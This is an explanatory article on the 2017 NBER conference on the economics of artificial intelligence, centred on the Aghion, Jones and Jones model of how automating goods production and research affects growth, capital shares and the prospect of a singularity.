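# Singularity and automation scenarios at the 2017 NBER conference on the economics of artificial intelligence

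## The Toronto conference and the growth theory behind it

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private American organisation that circulates academic economists' papers and hosts their meetings, held its first conference on the economics of artificial intelligence (AI) in Toronto on 13 and 14 September 2017. On the second morning, Philippe Aghion of the Collège de France, Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University and Charles Jones of Stanford University presented a paper that treats AI as the latest stage in two centuries of automation. They asked how economic growth changes as machines take over more of the tasks people now do, first in making goods and then in research, and when growth would accelerate without limit, which writers on technology call a singularity. Their conference draft (Aghion, Jones and Jones 2017) was marked "Preliminary and Incomplete". The finished version,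 *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, appeared in the conference volume in 2019.

### The meeting

Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, three economists at the University of Toronto, organised the conference. They thought economists had written little about AI and that most of this work drew on older technologies such as factory robots. Their invitation, which they reproduce in their *Introduction* to the volume, asked guests to think back to 1995, when the internet was about to change whole industries, and to imagine that leading economists had met then to decide what to study. A group of thirty would now do this for AI, looking ahead twenty years. Each guest wrote up ideas on a topic close to their own field, and the organisers assigned a discussant to each paper. They wanted open questions more than finished results, and they allowed participants to speculate. Aghion and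 his co-authors did so, writing on their second page that they were speculating and that their main aim was to help shape a research agenda.

A week later, *Videos from the Economics of AI Conference* (2017), a Digitopoly blog post from the organisers' side, called the meeting the "first fully fledged conference" on its subject and linked to videos of all the talks.

NBER's programme, *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), lists fourteen papers, seven on each day. Most dealt with more immediate matters than a singularity, such as privacy, international trade, market design and competition between firms. Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock, both then at MIT, and Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago asked why measured productivity growth had halved in a decade while AI kept improving. They thought slow adoption was the most likely reason. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Northwestern,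 disagreed with colleagues who expected stagnation. He saw no technological reason for growth in welfare to slow down. So economists in 2017 were worried that growth was too slow. NBER's summary of the meeting includes eight abstracts, and only the one by Aghion and his co-authors mentions singularities or superintelligence, although Joseph Stiglitz of Columbia University and Anton Korinek, then at Johns Hopkins University, closed their chapter on income distribution with a speculative discussion of superhuman AI. This count shouldn't be given too much weight, since the guests were writing on their specialities and few economists specialised in singularities.

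Three computer scientists who had helped to develop deep learning, the technique behind most of the recent progress in AI, spoke on a panel at dinner on 13 September. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and Google, Yann LeCun of New York University and Facebook, and Ruslan Salakhutdinov of Carnegie Mellon University and Apple told the economists what the technology could do and what they expected of it. Earlier that day, the investor Vinod Khosla had spoken at lunch, and Susan Athey, Austan Goolsbee and Lawrence Summers had discussed policy. Aghion and his co-authors presented their paper at 10:30 the next morning. Their discussant, Patrick Francois of the University of British Columbia, asked what work people would have left if machines did everything better. The organisers, joined by Catherine Tucker of MIT, later held further meetings in Toronto under the same title, according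 to NBER's programmes for 2018 and 2019.

### Output, capital and ideas

Growth theory starts from a production function, an equation that gives an economy's output for any combination of inputs. A common version is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, software), L is labour and A is the state of technology. Economists call this form Cobb-Douglas. The exponent α lies between zero and one, and in a competitive economy it also equals the capital share, the part of national income that goes to the owners of capital. The rest is the labour share.

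An economy can manufacture capital but not workers. Each year people invest a fraction s of output Y in new capital while a fraction δ of the existing capital K wears out, so the stock changes by sY − δK. Investment alone cannot sustain growth forever when production also needs labour. If α is one third, doubling capital while labour stays the same raises output by only 26 percent. Each round of investment therefore adds less output than the one before, while depreciation rises in proportion to the stock. An economy that invests 20 percent of its output and loses 5 percent of its capital each year stops growing when its capital is worth four years of output. After that, only more workers or better technology can raise production. Full automation would remove this limit. If machines could do everything that workers do, doubling the machines would double output, and investment alone could sustain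 growth.

Technology is different again, because many people can use the same idea at once. A thousand factories can build lathes from one design, even though they can't share a single lathe. Economists therefore call ideas "nonrival". In 1990, Paul Romer worked out what this means for growth. With existing ideas, doubling the machines and workers is enough to double output, so doubling the ideas as well must more than double it. These increasing returns allow living standards to keep rising, and are why growth theorists regard automating research as a more drastic step than automating factories. As long as people have to find the ideas, the number of researchers limits the pace of discovery. If machines could find ideas unaided, the economy could multiply them at will.

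In 1961 the Cambridge economist Nicholas Kaldor set out some regularities of modern growth, among them that the growth rate and the capital share stay roughly steady over long periods. Aghion and colleagues consider this a good description of the United States for most of the twentieth century. Any theory that automation speeds up growth has to explain this stability, because automation was going on the whole time. Steam engines, electric motors and computers took over one task after another, yet growth did not surge and the owners of capital did not end up with all the income. However, Jeffrey Sachs of Columbia wrote in Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that Kaldor's regularities had visibly broken down since around 2000.

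### Substitution and the Baumol effect

How much an abundance of machines can do for an economy depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. Formally, it is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by one percent. Cobb-Douglas production has an elasticity of exactly one. A more general production function, with equal weights on capital and labour and technology left out, is

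Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

and its elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ), so that a negative ρ means an elasticity below one. The table holds labour at one unit, adds more and more capital, and gives the output.

| Elasticity of substitution | ρ | Output with 1 unit of capital | With 10 units | With 100 units | With unlimited capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.98 | Never above 2 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
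| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 4.3 | 30 | No ceiling |

If the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour is one half, no quantity of machines can double output, because labour is essential and its supply is fixed. If it is two, the economy would produce something even with no workers. William Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, considered the key question to be whether information can replace conventional inputs such as labour, energy and natural resources easily enough. If it can't, he argued, even very rapid progress in computing eventually stops mattering to the economy.

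The same logic applies to what people buy, as William Baumol described in 1967. Suppose a chair and a haircut each take an hour of work, and people buy one haircut for every chair. Then factories learn to make chairs ten times as fast, while a haircut still takes an hour. Barbers' pay has to keep up with factory pay or nobody would stay in the trade, so a haircut now costs as much as ten chairs. A chair and a haircut together take 1.1 hours of work instead of two, so the economy produces only 1.8 times as many pairs as before. Haircuts now account for 91 percent of spending. If chairmaking becomes ten times as fast again, the economy produces only 9 percent more.

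In reality people would buy more chairs as chairs got cheaper, so the fixed pairing is an extreme case. But spending still shifts towards haircuts, more slowly, whenever the elasticity is below one. This is the Baumol effect, or Baumol's cost disease, in which essential activities that improve slowly take a growing share of spending and hold back overall growth. Such activities are called bottlenecks, or weak links. Aghion and colleagues give the example of farming, whose share of national output is falling towards zero even though its productivity has risen enormously. They suspect that the share of whatever AI does well would fall in a similar way, and that the remaining human tasks would become bottlenecks, like haircuts.

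Nordhaus calls the opposite case "cost euphoria". If the elasticity is above one, buyers shift from the slow-growing industry to the fast-growing one as prices change, and the growth rate of the whole economy rises towards that of its fastest-growing part. The theory does not determine which case is real, so economists have to measure the elasticity.

### What "singularity" meant

The word "singularity" came to economics from mathematics and physics by way of computer science. Writers often credit it to the mathematician John von Neumann. Nordhaus traced the attribution to a 1958 tribute by Stanislaw Ulam, who recalled a conversation about technology speeding up until it seemed to approach an "essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The remark was about technology in general and did not mention thinking machines.

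I. J. Good, a British mathematician, described the mechanism in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, took up the idea in 1993. Aghion and colleagues read him as expecting intelligence to become infinite within a finite time. They attribute the same expectation to Good, though in the passage that Nordhaus quotes, Good claims only that machines would leave human intelligence "far behind". Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, argued in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that nonbiological intelligence would bring about an intelligence explosion, and put the singularity at around 2045.

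These authors were describing machines and minds, but economists need a definition in terms of output. Nordhaus used "singularity" to mean a boundary after which economic growth accelerates sharply. The economist Robin Hanson used it still more loosely in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, to mean an overwhelming break with past trends, which would make the industrial revolution a singularity too. Aghion and colleagues distinguished two types of growth explosion. In Type I, growth rates rise without limit but stay finite at every date, which is how they read Kurzweil. In Type II, output becomes infinite at a finite date. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense, and it seems to them to be what Vinge had in mind.

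### What economists had already modelled

Many of these ideas were old by September 2017. In 1821, David Ricardo worried about machines replacing workers. Herbert Simon, an economist and computer science pioneer, wrote in 1965 that computers would be able to do anything a man can do "in our time", but he expected productivity to keep rising at about the same rate. Nordhaus doubts that these two beliefs are consistent. He objects that Simon assumed capital's share of income would stay nearly constant, when machines that can duplicate people might well raise it.

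Formal models of the kind the 2017 chapter builds on came later. Joseph Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, modelled inventions that save labour but need more capital, and used them to explain why productivity differs so much between countries. Hanson's *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998) added machines that can replace workers to a textbook growth model. In his reworked version, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, world output growth rose from 4.3 to 45 percent a year with parameters he considered conservative. Nordhaus wrote a growth model that contains a singularity, devised tests of whether one was approaching, and concluded from recent American data that it was not near. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2016), in *The Race Between Machine and Man*, modelled inventors who can either automate old tasks or create new ones for labour,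 and found conditions under which automation and the creation of tasks keep pace with each other and growth stays balanced.

Growth theorists already knew from Romer's work that growth rates tend to infinity if inventive effort has increasing returns. According to Nordhaus, empirical economists did not take this prospect seriously, because productivity growth had not accelerated and the assumption of no diminishing returns to research looked implausible. Hanson assumed diminishing returns to keep runaway growth out of his main results. When he let technology improve with accumulated experience, cutting labour's share parameter from 0.25 to 0.24 left the model with no steady growth path.

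The 2017 chapter is therefore new in fewer ways than the fame of its subject might suggest. Zeira's equations, in the form the chapter gives them, have an elasticity of one, as does Hanson's version with many kinds of job, so a few tasks that still need humans cannot cap output in either model. Aghion and colleagues set the elasticity below one and let automation proceed task by task, which brings the Baumol effect into the theory of automation. They acknowledge that a 2016 model by Hemous and Olsen, who were mainly interested in wage inequality, is closely related. The chapter's bolder step was to apply the same task-by-task equation to research and ask when it yields a growth explosion. According to the survey *Economic growth under transformative AI*, most of the earlier mathematical models of a singularity in Anders Sandberg's 2013 overview did not specify how AI would interact with a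 standard economic model. With the automation of production and research in one framework, an economist could work out how an economy might automate nearly everything and still grow at a steady pace, and which changes in the assumptions would make its growth explode.

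## Theory: automating the production of goods and services

The 2017 chapter builds on Zeira's 1998 model, in which machines take over tasks from workers one after another. Growth in that model speeds up as automation advances, which is hard to reconcile with twentieth-century growth. Aghion and colleagues resolved this conflict by assuming that every task is essential.

### Zeira's model

In its simplest form, the economy makes a single final good by combining n tasks:

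Y = A × X₁^α₁ × X₂^α₂ × … × Xₙ^αₙ

Xᵢ is the amount of task i, and the exponents are the task weights, which add up to one. One worker produces one unit of any task. Once inventors have automated a task, one unit of capital can produce one unit of it instead.

Suppose there are three tasks of equal weight and machines can do only the first. All the capital goes into that task and the workers divide evenly between the other two, so

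Y = A × K^(1/3) × (L/2)^(2/3)

Apart from a constant, this is the Cobb-Douglas function with α equal to one third. If machines take over the second task as well, capital's exponent rises to two thirds. In Zeira's model, α is therefore both the weighted share of tasks that are automated and the capital share.

Now let technology A improve at a rate g, and let people invest a constant fraction of output. In the long run, capital then grows as fast as output. Output per worker grows by g because of better technology, and by another α percent for each percent of growth in capital per worker. Its growth rate g_y therefore satisfies

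g_y = g + α × g_y, which gives g_y = g / (1 − α)

Dividing by 1 − α accounts for the feedback from output to investment. If α is one third and technology improves by 1 percent, output first rises by 1 percent, and in time investment raises the capital stock by 1 percent too. That adds a third of a percent to output, which leads to more capital, and so on until output has risen by 1.5 percent. With g at 1 percent a year, output per worker grows by 1.5 percent a year if machines do a third of the tasks, by 3 percent if they do two thirds, and by 10 percent if they do nine tenths.

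This prediction contradicts Kaldor's observation that growth and the capital share stay roughly constant over time. If the share of tasks done by machines had risen from a third to a half during the twentieth century, American growth should have risen from 1.5 to 2 percent a year, and the capital share from a third to a half. Neither showed such a trend for most of the century.

Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, list it as a shortcoming of Zeira's 1998 model that labour's share of output goes to zero in the long run. They keep the model's account of why firms automate, in which a firm buys a machine only if wages are high enough to make the machine cheaper than workers. Each round of automation gives the remaining workers more capital to work with, which raises their wages and makes the next machine worth buying.

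### New tasks for old

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, inventors automate existing tasks and also create new ones, which people do better than machines. If they create tasks as fast as they automate them, the automated share of tasks, the growth rate and the capital share all stay constant.

In a summary for general readers, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) give the example of the British industrial revolution, which mechanised textiles, metalworking and parts of mining but also created work in engineering, repair, management and finance. They associate new job titles with about 60 percent of the roughly 50 million jobs that the United States added between 1980 and 2015.

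In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, market incentives push automation and the creation of new tasks to keep pace with each other. Automation lowers the cost of producing with labour, which makes further automation less profitable and creating new labour-using tasks more profitable. But if capital is cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, the economy automates every task. If automation becomes easier to invent, the economy settles on a new steady path with a lower labour share of income.

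The economist Wassily Leontief once compared workers to the horses that engines had replaced. Acemoglu and Restrepo reply that people, unlike horses, have a comparative advantage in new and more complex tasks. Their model assumes this advantage. Historical examples support the assumption for looms and computers, which could do only what people designed or programmed them to do. But an AI that learned new tasks as quickly as people do would remove the advantage, and new tasks would then no longer protect labour's share of income.

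Nakamura and Zeira also add new tasks, and they find that unemployment due to automation shrinks towards zero. But they assume that labour's share stays above zero, so they cannot use their model to explain why it would.

### An economy in which every task is essential

Aghion and colleagues left the list of tasks fixed and let machines take over nearly all of it. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks below one, so that ρ is negative and every task is essential. The tasks form a continuum from 0 to 1. Machines do a fraction β of them, the automated share, and people do the rest. Because all tasks are alike, each automated task gets K/β units of capital and each remaining task gets L/(1 − β) units of labour. Output is

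Y = A × [β(K/β)^ρ + (1 − β)(L/(1 − β))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The printed chapter gives ρ the wrong sign where it introduces this kind of production function, and its formula for the labour share has β where it should have 1 − β. Charles Jones marks both corrections in the copy on his website. The October 2017 working paper by Aghion and colleagues has the correct sign but the same error in the labour share. In *Evaluation 2 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'*, a public review commissioned by The Unjournal, Trammell (2023) counted ten errors in the chapter and judged that none overturned its main conclusions.

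The equation is easier to read with ρ = −1, which means an elasticity of one half. It then becomes

Y = A / [β²/K + (1 − β)²/L]

Adding capital shrinks the first term in the brackets but doesn't change the second. With one unit of labour and A equal to one, output can't exceed 1/(1 − β)², however many machines there are. Automation raises this limit, from 4 when machines do half of the tasks to 100 when they do nine tenths.

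### Why automation works like extra labour

The same production function can be written as Y = A × F(BK, CL), where

B = β^((1−ρ)/ρ) and C = (1 − β)^((1−ρ)/ρ)

B and C are the effective productivity of a unit of capital and a unit of labour. With ρ = −1, they equal 1/β² and 1/(1 − β)², where β is the automated share. If that share rises from 50 to 60 percent, B falls from 4 to 2.8 and C rises from 4 to 6.25. Automation therefore has the same effect on output as making workers more productive, which economists call labour-augmenting, and making capital less productive, which they call capital-depleting.

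This result surprised Aghion and colleagues, since one would expect a machine that can do more things to make capital more productive. Automation spreads the existing machines over more tasks, so each task gets less capital, while workers move into fewer tasks, each of which gets more labour. When every task is essential and labour is the scarce input, the extra labour in the remaining tasks raises output. With an elasticity above one, the result reverses and automation augments capital.

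Automating more tasks therefore raises output only when capital is plentiful enough that each automated task gets more capital than each remaining task gets labour (K/β > L/(1 − β)). With one unit each of capital and labour, moving from 50 to 60 percent automation would reduce output from 2 to 1.92, so firms would leave the additional tasks to people. With ten units of capital and one of labour, the same step would raise output by 40 percent.

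The result also clears up an old puzzle in growth theory. In 1961 Hirofumi Uzawa proved that an economy can grow at a steady rate with steady factor shares only if technical progress acts like an increase in labour. This suggests workers moving ever faster beside machines that never change, which Trammell finds absurd. Most visible progress consists of more capable machinery. In the 2017 model, machines take over more and more of the work, and this still affects output as additional labour would. Trammell thinks the model belongs in all but the most elementary introductions to growth theory.

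Acemoglu and Restrepo's new tasks are hard to fit into this economy. If every task is essential, adding tasks spreads the same workers more thinly. With ρ = −1 and no machines, doubling the number of tasks would cut output to a quarter. *Economic growth under transformative AI* concludes that nobody would gain from creating tasks under these conditions. Nakamura and Zeira avoid the problem by setting the elasticity above one. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, the number of tasks stays constant because each new task replaces an old one, and people are more productive at the newer tasks.

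Growth rates and factor shares alone, however, can't show which of the two explanations accounts for the economy's stability in the twentieth century. An economy that keeps replacing old tasks with new ones behaves almost exactly like one with a fixed automated share and steadily improving workers. In the 2017 model, the automated share approaches 100 percent, and the economy also grows as if its workers were steadily improving. To tell the explanations apart, one would need to know whether people's remaining work consists of new tasks or of old ones that have not yet been automated.

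### The race over the capital share

In Zeira's model the capital share equals the automated share. Aghion and colleagues break that link. In their model the ratio of capital's income to labour's income is

(β/(1 − β))^(1−ρ) × (K/L)^ρ

The first factor rises with automation, because capital earns income from more tasks. The second falls as capital accumulates, because ρ is negative. This is the Baumol effect, in which more machines make automated goods cheaper and shrink their share of spending. The table shows each force in turn, with ρ = −1, A = 1 and one unit of labour.

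| | Automated share | Units of capital | Output | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 10 | 3.6 | 9% |
| After more automation | 60% | 10 | 5.1 | 18% |
| After capital then doubles | 60% | 20 | 5.6 | 10% |

Automation doubles the capital share, and the additional machines reverse most of that increase. Whether the share rises or falls over time depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to the growth in machines.

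Suppose machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks every year. Workers then concentrate on 1 percent fewer tasks, and each task gets 1 percent more labour. Since C is 1/(1 − β)², labour's effective productivity grows by about 2 percent a year. Meanwhile, β approaches one, so B also approaches one and capital's productivity stops falling. The economy then behaves like a textbook economy with steadily improving workers, in which capital and output both grow by 2 percent a year.

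If 5 percent of the capital stock wears out each year, the economy has to invest 7 percent of its capital stock every year to grow by 2 percent. Saving and investing 21 percent of output covers this when capital is worth three years of output. In the limit, the capital share is (K/Y)^ρ, which is one third when ρ = −1. The two forces' effects on the capital share cancel because (β/(1 − β))² and K/L both grow by 2 percent a year.

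If people did all the tasks at the start, they would still do 37 percent of them after a century, 5 percent after three centuries and less than 1 percent after five. But the Baumol effect would keep their share of income at about two thirds.

Faster automation changes the shares. In the next table, only the speed of automation varies, while the saving rate stays at 21 percent and depreciation at 5 percent.

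| Remaining tasks automated each year | Long-run growth | Capital, in years of output | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 3.0 | 33% |
| 2% | 4% | 2.3 | 43% |
| 4% | 8% | 1.6 | 62% |
| 8% | 16% | 1.0 | 100% |

Pascual Restrepo worked out this limit for Aghion and his co-authors, who credit him in a footnote. If automation is fast enough relative to investment, the capital share goes to one. In the example, this happens once machines take over 8 percent of the remaining tasks each year. That pace halves the number of remaining tasks in less than nine years, compared with about seventy years at 1 percent.

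Beyond that point, the economy can't build machines fast enough to use them for every task they can do. According to *Economic growth under transformative AI*, people and machines then work on the same tasks, a worker earns what a machine would cost to rent, and wages stop rising. In the example, growth cannot exceed 16 percent a year, which is the saving rate minus depreciation. Labour's share of income can therefore fall almost to zero without a growth explosion, as long as technology does not also improve in other ways.

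The reassuring result at 1 percent also depends on the saving rate. If that rate fell from 21 to 14 percent, capital would be worth two years of output and its share would settle at one half. Seth Benzell, who also reviewed the chapter by Aghion and colleagues for The Unjournal, considers the constant saving rate their main oversight. In models by him and others, young people save from their wages and old people spend their savings. Automation shifts income from the young to the old, and investment can fall so far that later generations produce less than earlier ones. This decline cannot happen in the 2017 model because people save the same fraction of income whoever earns it.

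### Three simulations

Aghion and colleagues did not model what determines the speed of automation. They chose three paths for the automated share and simulated the results.

The first is the case worked through above, in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Aghion and colleagues start with no automation and set the pace so that labour's effective productivity grows by 2 percent a year. Their slides chart the results over 500 years. The capital share starts at zero and levels off at about one third, while the automated share of tasks approaches 100 percent and growth becomes steady. They call this asymptotic balanced growth because the economy approaches its steady path but never quite reaches it. The slides don't give the fraction of tasks machines do today, so it is unclear how far along this path a real economy would be.

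It also requires that automation be the only form of technical progress, so that machines take over new tasks but never get better at the ones they already do. The authors find this too extreme, since farmers went from the plough to the tractor and then to the combine harvester. They note that growth could still be balanced if better machines raised capital's productivity at exactly the rate at which automation lowers it. They expect this coincidence to be rare, although a 2017 model by Grossman and colleagues gives a reason why something similar might happen.

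Later work by one of the three authors casts further doubt on the assumption. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a preliminary paper on key sectors of the American economy, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that the productivity of capital has grown at least 5 percentage points a year faster than labour productivity and general productivity combined. They argue that the main benefit of automation has been to move tasks to machines that improve rapidly, a benefit the first simulation leaves out.

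In the second simulation, technology A improves by 2 percent a year, and automation advances at exactly the pace that holds the capital share constant. With ρ = −1, the automated share of tasks, β, must grow at (1 − β)/2 times the growth rate of capital per worker, so its growth must slow relative to that of capital per worker as fewer tasks remain. The paper calls this a knife-edge condition.

Even so, growth is not steady. With a constant capital share, output grows at

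g_Y = g_A + β × g_K

where g_A is the growth rate of technology and g_K that of capital. As β rises, a given growth rate of capital adds more to output, so growth accelerates. If capital kept pace with output, the equation would give growth of g_A/(1 − β), which is Zeira's formula again with the automated share in place of the exponent. A constant capital share therefore tells an observer little about whether growth is about to speed up. Without improvements in A, on the other hand, growth would fade to zero. After 150 years the authors stop automation. Capital per worker goes on rising, so the capital share falls, and growth drops back towards 2 percent as labour becomes the bottleneck.

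The third simulation was meant to look more like the data. Thirty years of automation alternate with thirty years in which no new task is automated, and A improves by 0.4 percent a year throughout. The capital share rises during automation and falls during the pauses. The paper highlights year 100, when the capital share is fairly high and growth fairly low, and calls the result "at least superficially similar" to the recent experience of the United States.

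The simulation is weak support for the model. The paper reports that other parameter values would produce a wide range of outcomes, including a capital share that is higher after year 100 instead of lower. Trammell calls the simulation ad hoc and finds it unsurprising that a fluctuating input yields a fluctuating output. He also thinks it hides one of the model's strengths, which is that the capital share rises over time without approaching one. In the figures Thomas Piketty published in 2014, the capital share and the ratio of capital to output rose together. An ordinary production function with a fixed elasticity of substitution can produce that combination only if capital easily replaces labour, which much other evidence contradicts. In the 2017 model, advancing automation can raise both while labour remains essential.

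All three simulations take the path of automation as given. Aghion and colleagues considered letting research determine it, as Acemoglu and Restrepo do, and found that the automated share could then rise faster or more slowly than the prices of automated goods fell, depending on details that economists did not know enough to specify.

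## Theory: automating the production of ideas

In the simulations so far, technology improved at a fixed rate or not at all, and its improvement required no research. Aghion and colleagues next divide research into tasks, as they did with production, and ask what happens when machines take over those tasks. They give examples from their own work, including distributing papers, obtaining data from libraries, solving mathematical problems and computing equilibria. Outside economics, machines were helping to run experiments, sequence genomes and explore chemical reactions and new materials.

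### The idea production function

To keep things simple, the model has workers produce goods without capital, so that Y = A × L, and puts all the machines into research. Output per worker then equals A, the stock of ideas, and grows exactly as fast as it does. The idea production function gives the flow of new ideas:

new ideas per year = A^φ × F(BK, CS)

S is the number of researchers. F, B and C are defined as in the production of goods, except that β is now the automated share of research tasks. Automation therefore raises the effective productivity of researchers, C, and lowers that of machines, B.

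The exponent φ measures the returns to existing knowledge. If the stock of ideas doubles, the same research effort yields twice as many new ideas a year when φ is 1, the same number when φ is 0, and a quarter as many when φ is −2.

### Why growth has depended on population

Without automation, the equation reduces to a model that Charles Jones, one of the three authors, published in 1995. Romer had set φ at one, which makes ideas grow at a rate proportional to the number of researchers, so an economy with twice as many researchers should grow twice as fast. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, rejected this prediction as inconsistent with the record of the industrial economies and proposed a φ below one. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, put φ at about −2 for the American economy, where productivity growth has been steady or falling although research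 effort has multiplied.

The growth rate of ideas is the number of new ideas divided by the stock, or

g_A = S / A^(1−φ)

If the number of researchers stays the same, growth fades as A rises. With φ at zero, for instance, they add the same number of ideas every year to an ever larger stock. Growth stays constant only if S grows as fast as A^(1−φ), which gives

g_A = g_S / (1 − φ)

where g_S is the growth rate of the number of researchers. In the long run, this cannot exceed population growth. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, ideas and output per worker grow by 1 percent when φ is zero and by 0.33 percent when φ is −2.

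Better education cannot replace population growth here. Researchers with twenty years of schooling are more productive than people with none, but only by a constant factor, and the next generation with the same schooling will be no better. For the quality of researchers to grow exponentially, children whose parents had twice as much human capital would have to learn twice as much per hour. Jones finds essentially no evidence that they do.

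### A single round of automation

Suppose machines take over more research tasks and automation then stops. If the elasticity is below one and capital keeps growing relative to the number of researchers, machines eventually become so plentiful that only the number of researchers limits discovery, and F approaches CS. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the same bottleneck in AI research, where human labour could hold back progress if AI agents can help with only part of the work.

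With an elasticity of one half, raising the automated share from 50 to 60 percent has the same effect as hiring 56 percent more researchers. If the stock of ideas was growing by 1 percent a year and φ is zero, its growth jumps to 1.56 percent. But the larger stock then makes each percentage point of growth harder to achieve, and growth gradually returns to 1 percent. The economy ends up with 56 percent more ideas than it would otherwise have had, or 16 percent more if φ is −2.

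Economists call this a level effect, because it permanently raises the level of income but not its long-run growth rate. A growth effect would raise the growth rate permanently. The distinction matters less over a lifetime, because growth can take many decades to slow. In the example with φ at zero, growth is still 1.28 percent after fifty years and 1.15 percent after a century. Jones attributes only about 20 percent of American growth since 1950 to population growth. The rest came from better education, a larger share of people doing research and a better allocation of talent, none of which can improve forever.

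If φ equals one, automation permanently raises the growth rate. More ideas make it proportionally easier to find further ones, so if a fixed number of researchers become 56 percent more effective, growth rises from, say, 2 to 3.1 percent. Romer's version of this case conflicts with the evidence, but *Economic growth under transformative AI* describes another that does not. In that version, some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so additional researchers eventually add almost nothing, and growth can stay constant while their number rises. Automation then raises growth towards a ceiling but not beyond it.

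### Which elasticity?

With an elasticity of one, a single round of automation has a growth effect as long as the population is growing. Better ideas raise output, some of the additional output goes into research machines, and these help to find more ideas. Jones derives the long-run growth rate as

g_A = n / (1 − φ − α)

where n is population growth and α is the weighted share of research tasks that machines do. The formula resembles Zeira's, since a larger α strengthens the feedback through investment. If α reaches 1 − φ, growth explodes.

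With an elasticity above one, machines can do research without any people, and in the long run F depends only on capital. Aghion and colleagues conclude that incomes would then become infinite in finite time "under fairly general conditions", even if nobody automated another task. They give this as one reason to treat an elasticity below one as the natural case.

This reason is weaker than it looks, because with a constant population, growth explodes only if φ is above zero. Capital grows in line with output, A × L, so the flow of new ideas is proportional to A^(1+φ) × L. *Economic growth under transformative AI* applies an estimate equivalent to φ = −2 and finds that replacing researchers with capital would raise long-run growth only from a third to half of the population growth rate. The table compares the cases when the population and the number of researchers grow by 1 percent a year.

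| Elasticity between research tasks | Long-run growth of ideas, φ = 0 | Long-run growth of ideas, φ = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below one, with any fixed automated share short of 100% | 1% | 0.33% |
| One, with a third of tasks automated | 1.5% | 0.38% |
| One, with half of tasks automated | 2% | 0.40% |
| Above one | Rises without limit | 0.50% |

Jones later offered a better argument: computers, lasers and the internet automated much research over the past century, yet American growth did not speed up, as it should have with an elasticity of one. He adds that growth might have slowed without these tools, so the evidence is inconclusive. His own estimate of φ, −2, weakens the argument further, because at that value automating half of all research tasks would raise long-run growth by less than a tenth of a percentage point, too little to detect among the century's other changes.

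Direct estimates of the elasticity are therefore more useful. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, measured new ideas by American patent applications from 1968 to 2019 and estimated an elasticity of 0.7 to 0.8 between research capital and research labour. This supports the choice in the 2017 chapter, at least for the equipment that laboratories used in those years. The evidence for AI research is less clear. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline specification, computing power and researchers easily replace each other. When they allow for the growing size of the frontier models on which researchers have to test their ideas, they estimate an elasticity below one, which makes the two complements.

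The elasticity describes how well more of one research task makes up for less of another, whether people or machines perform them. A value below one therefore does not rule out AI replacing researchers. If machines could do every task, people would no longer be a bottleneck at any elasticity.

### Continuous automation

Now let machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks every year, as in the first simulation of goods production. With an elasticity of one half and a fraction of 1 percent, C grows by about 2 percent a year. As long as researchers remain the bottleneck, the growth rate of ideas is

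g_A = CS / A^(1−φ)

For this to stay constant, CS has to grow as fast as A^(1−φ), so that

g_A = (g_C + g_S) / (1 − φ)

where g_C is the growth rate of research labour's effective productivity. This is the 1995 result with one more term. Growth no longer requires an increasing number of researchers, because automation can increase their effective number instead.

If a thousand researchers start with a thousand tasks, one each, and machines take over half of the tasks in about seventy years, each remaining task then has two researchers. After another seventy years, each has four. Each time the number of tasks left to people halves, the same thousand people become four times as effective, because there are twice as many people on each task and half as many tasks that can limit research.

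With a fixed number of researchers and C growing by 2 percent a year, the formula gives growth of 2 percent if φ is zero and 0.67 percent if φ is −2. The second rate could not last, because capital would grow too slowly. Aghion and colleagues state in a footnote that capital has to grow faster than effective research labour, as it does, for example, when φ is above zero. Capital grows in line with output, which grows only as fast as ideas do when the number of workers is also fixed.

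| φ | Growth of ideas by the formula | Growth of capital | Growth of effective research labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| −2 | 0.67% | 0.67% | 2% |

In the last row, the economy gradually runs short of machines for the tasks it has automated. Each unit of any task takes one machine or one researcher, so total research effort can never exceed K + S, however people and machines divide the work. Research effort therefore cannot keep growing by 2 percent a year when the number of machines grows by 0.67 percent and the number of people stays constant. Ideas then arrive more slowly, output and investment also slow down, and long-run growth gradually falls to zero. The formula still works when φ is exactly zero, as long as people save enough to supply the machines.

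In this model, automation can therefore replace population growth only if φ is not negative. With φ at −2 and a population growing by 1 percent a year, even the fastest automation could raise long-run growth only from 0.33 to 0.5 percent, the same limit as with an elasticity above one. If research began with plenty of machines, they would take a long time to become scarce, because the ratio of capital to effective research labour would halve only about every fifty years.

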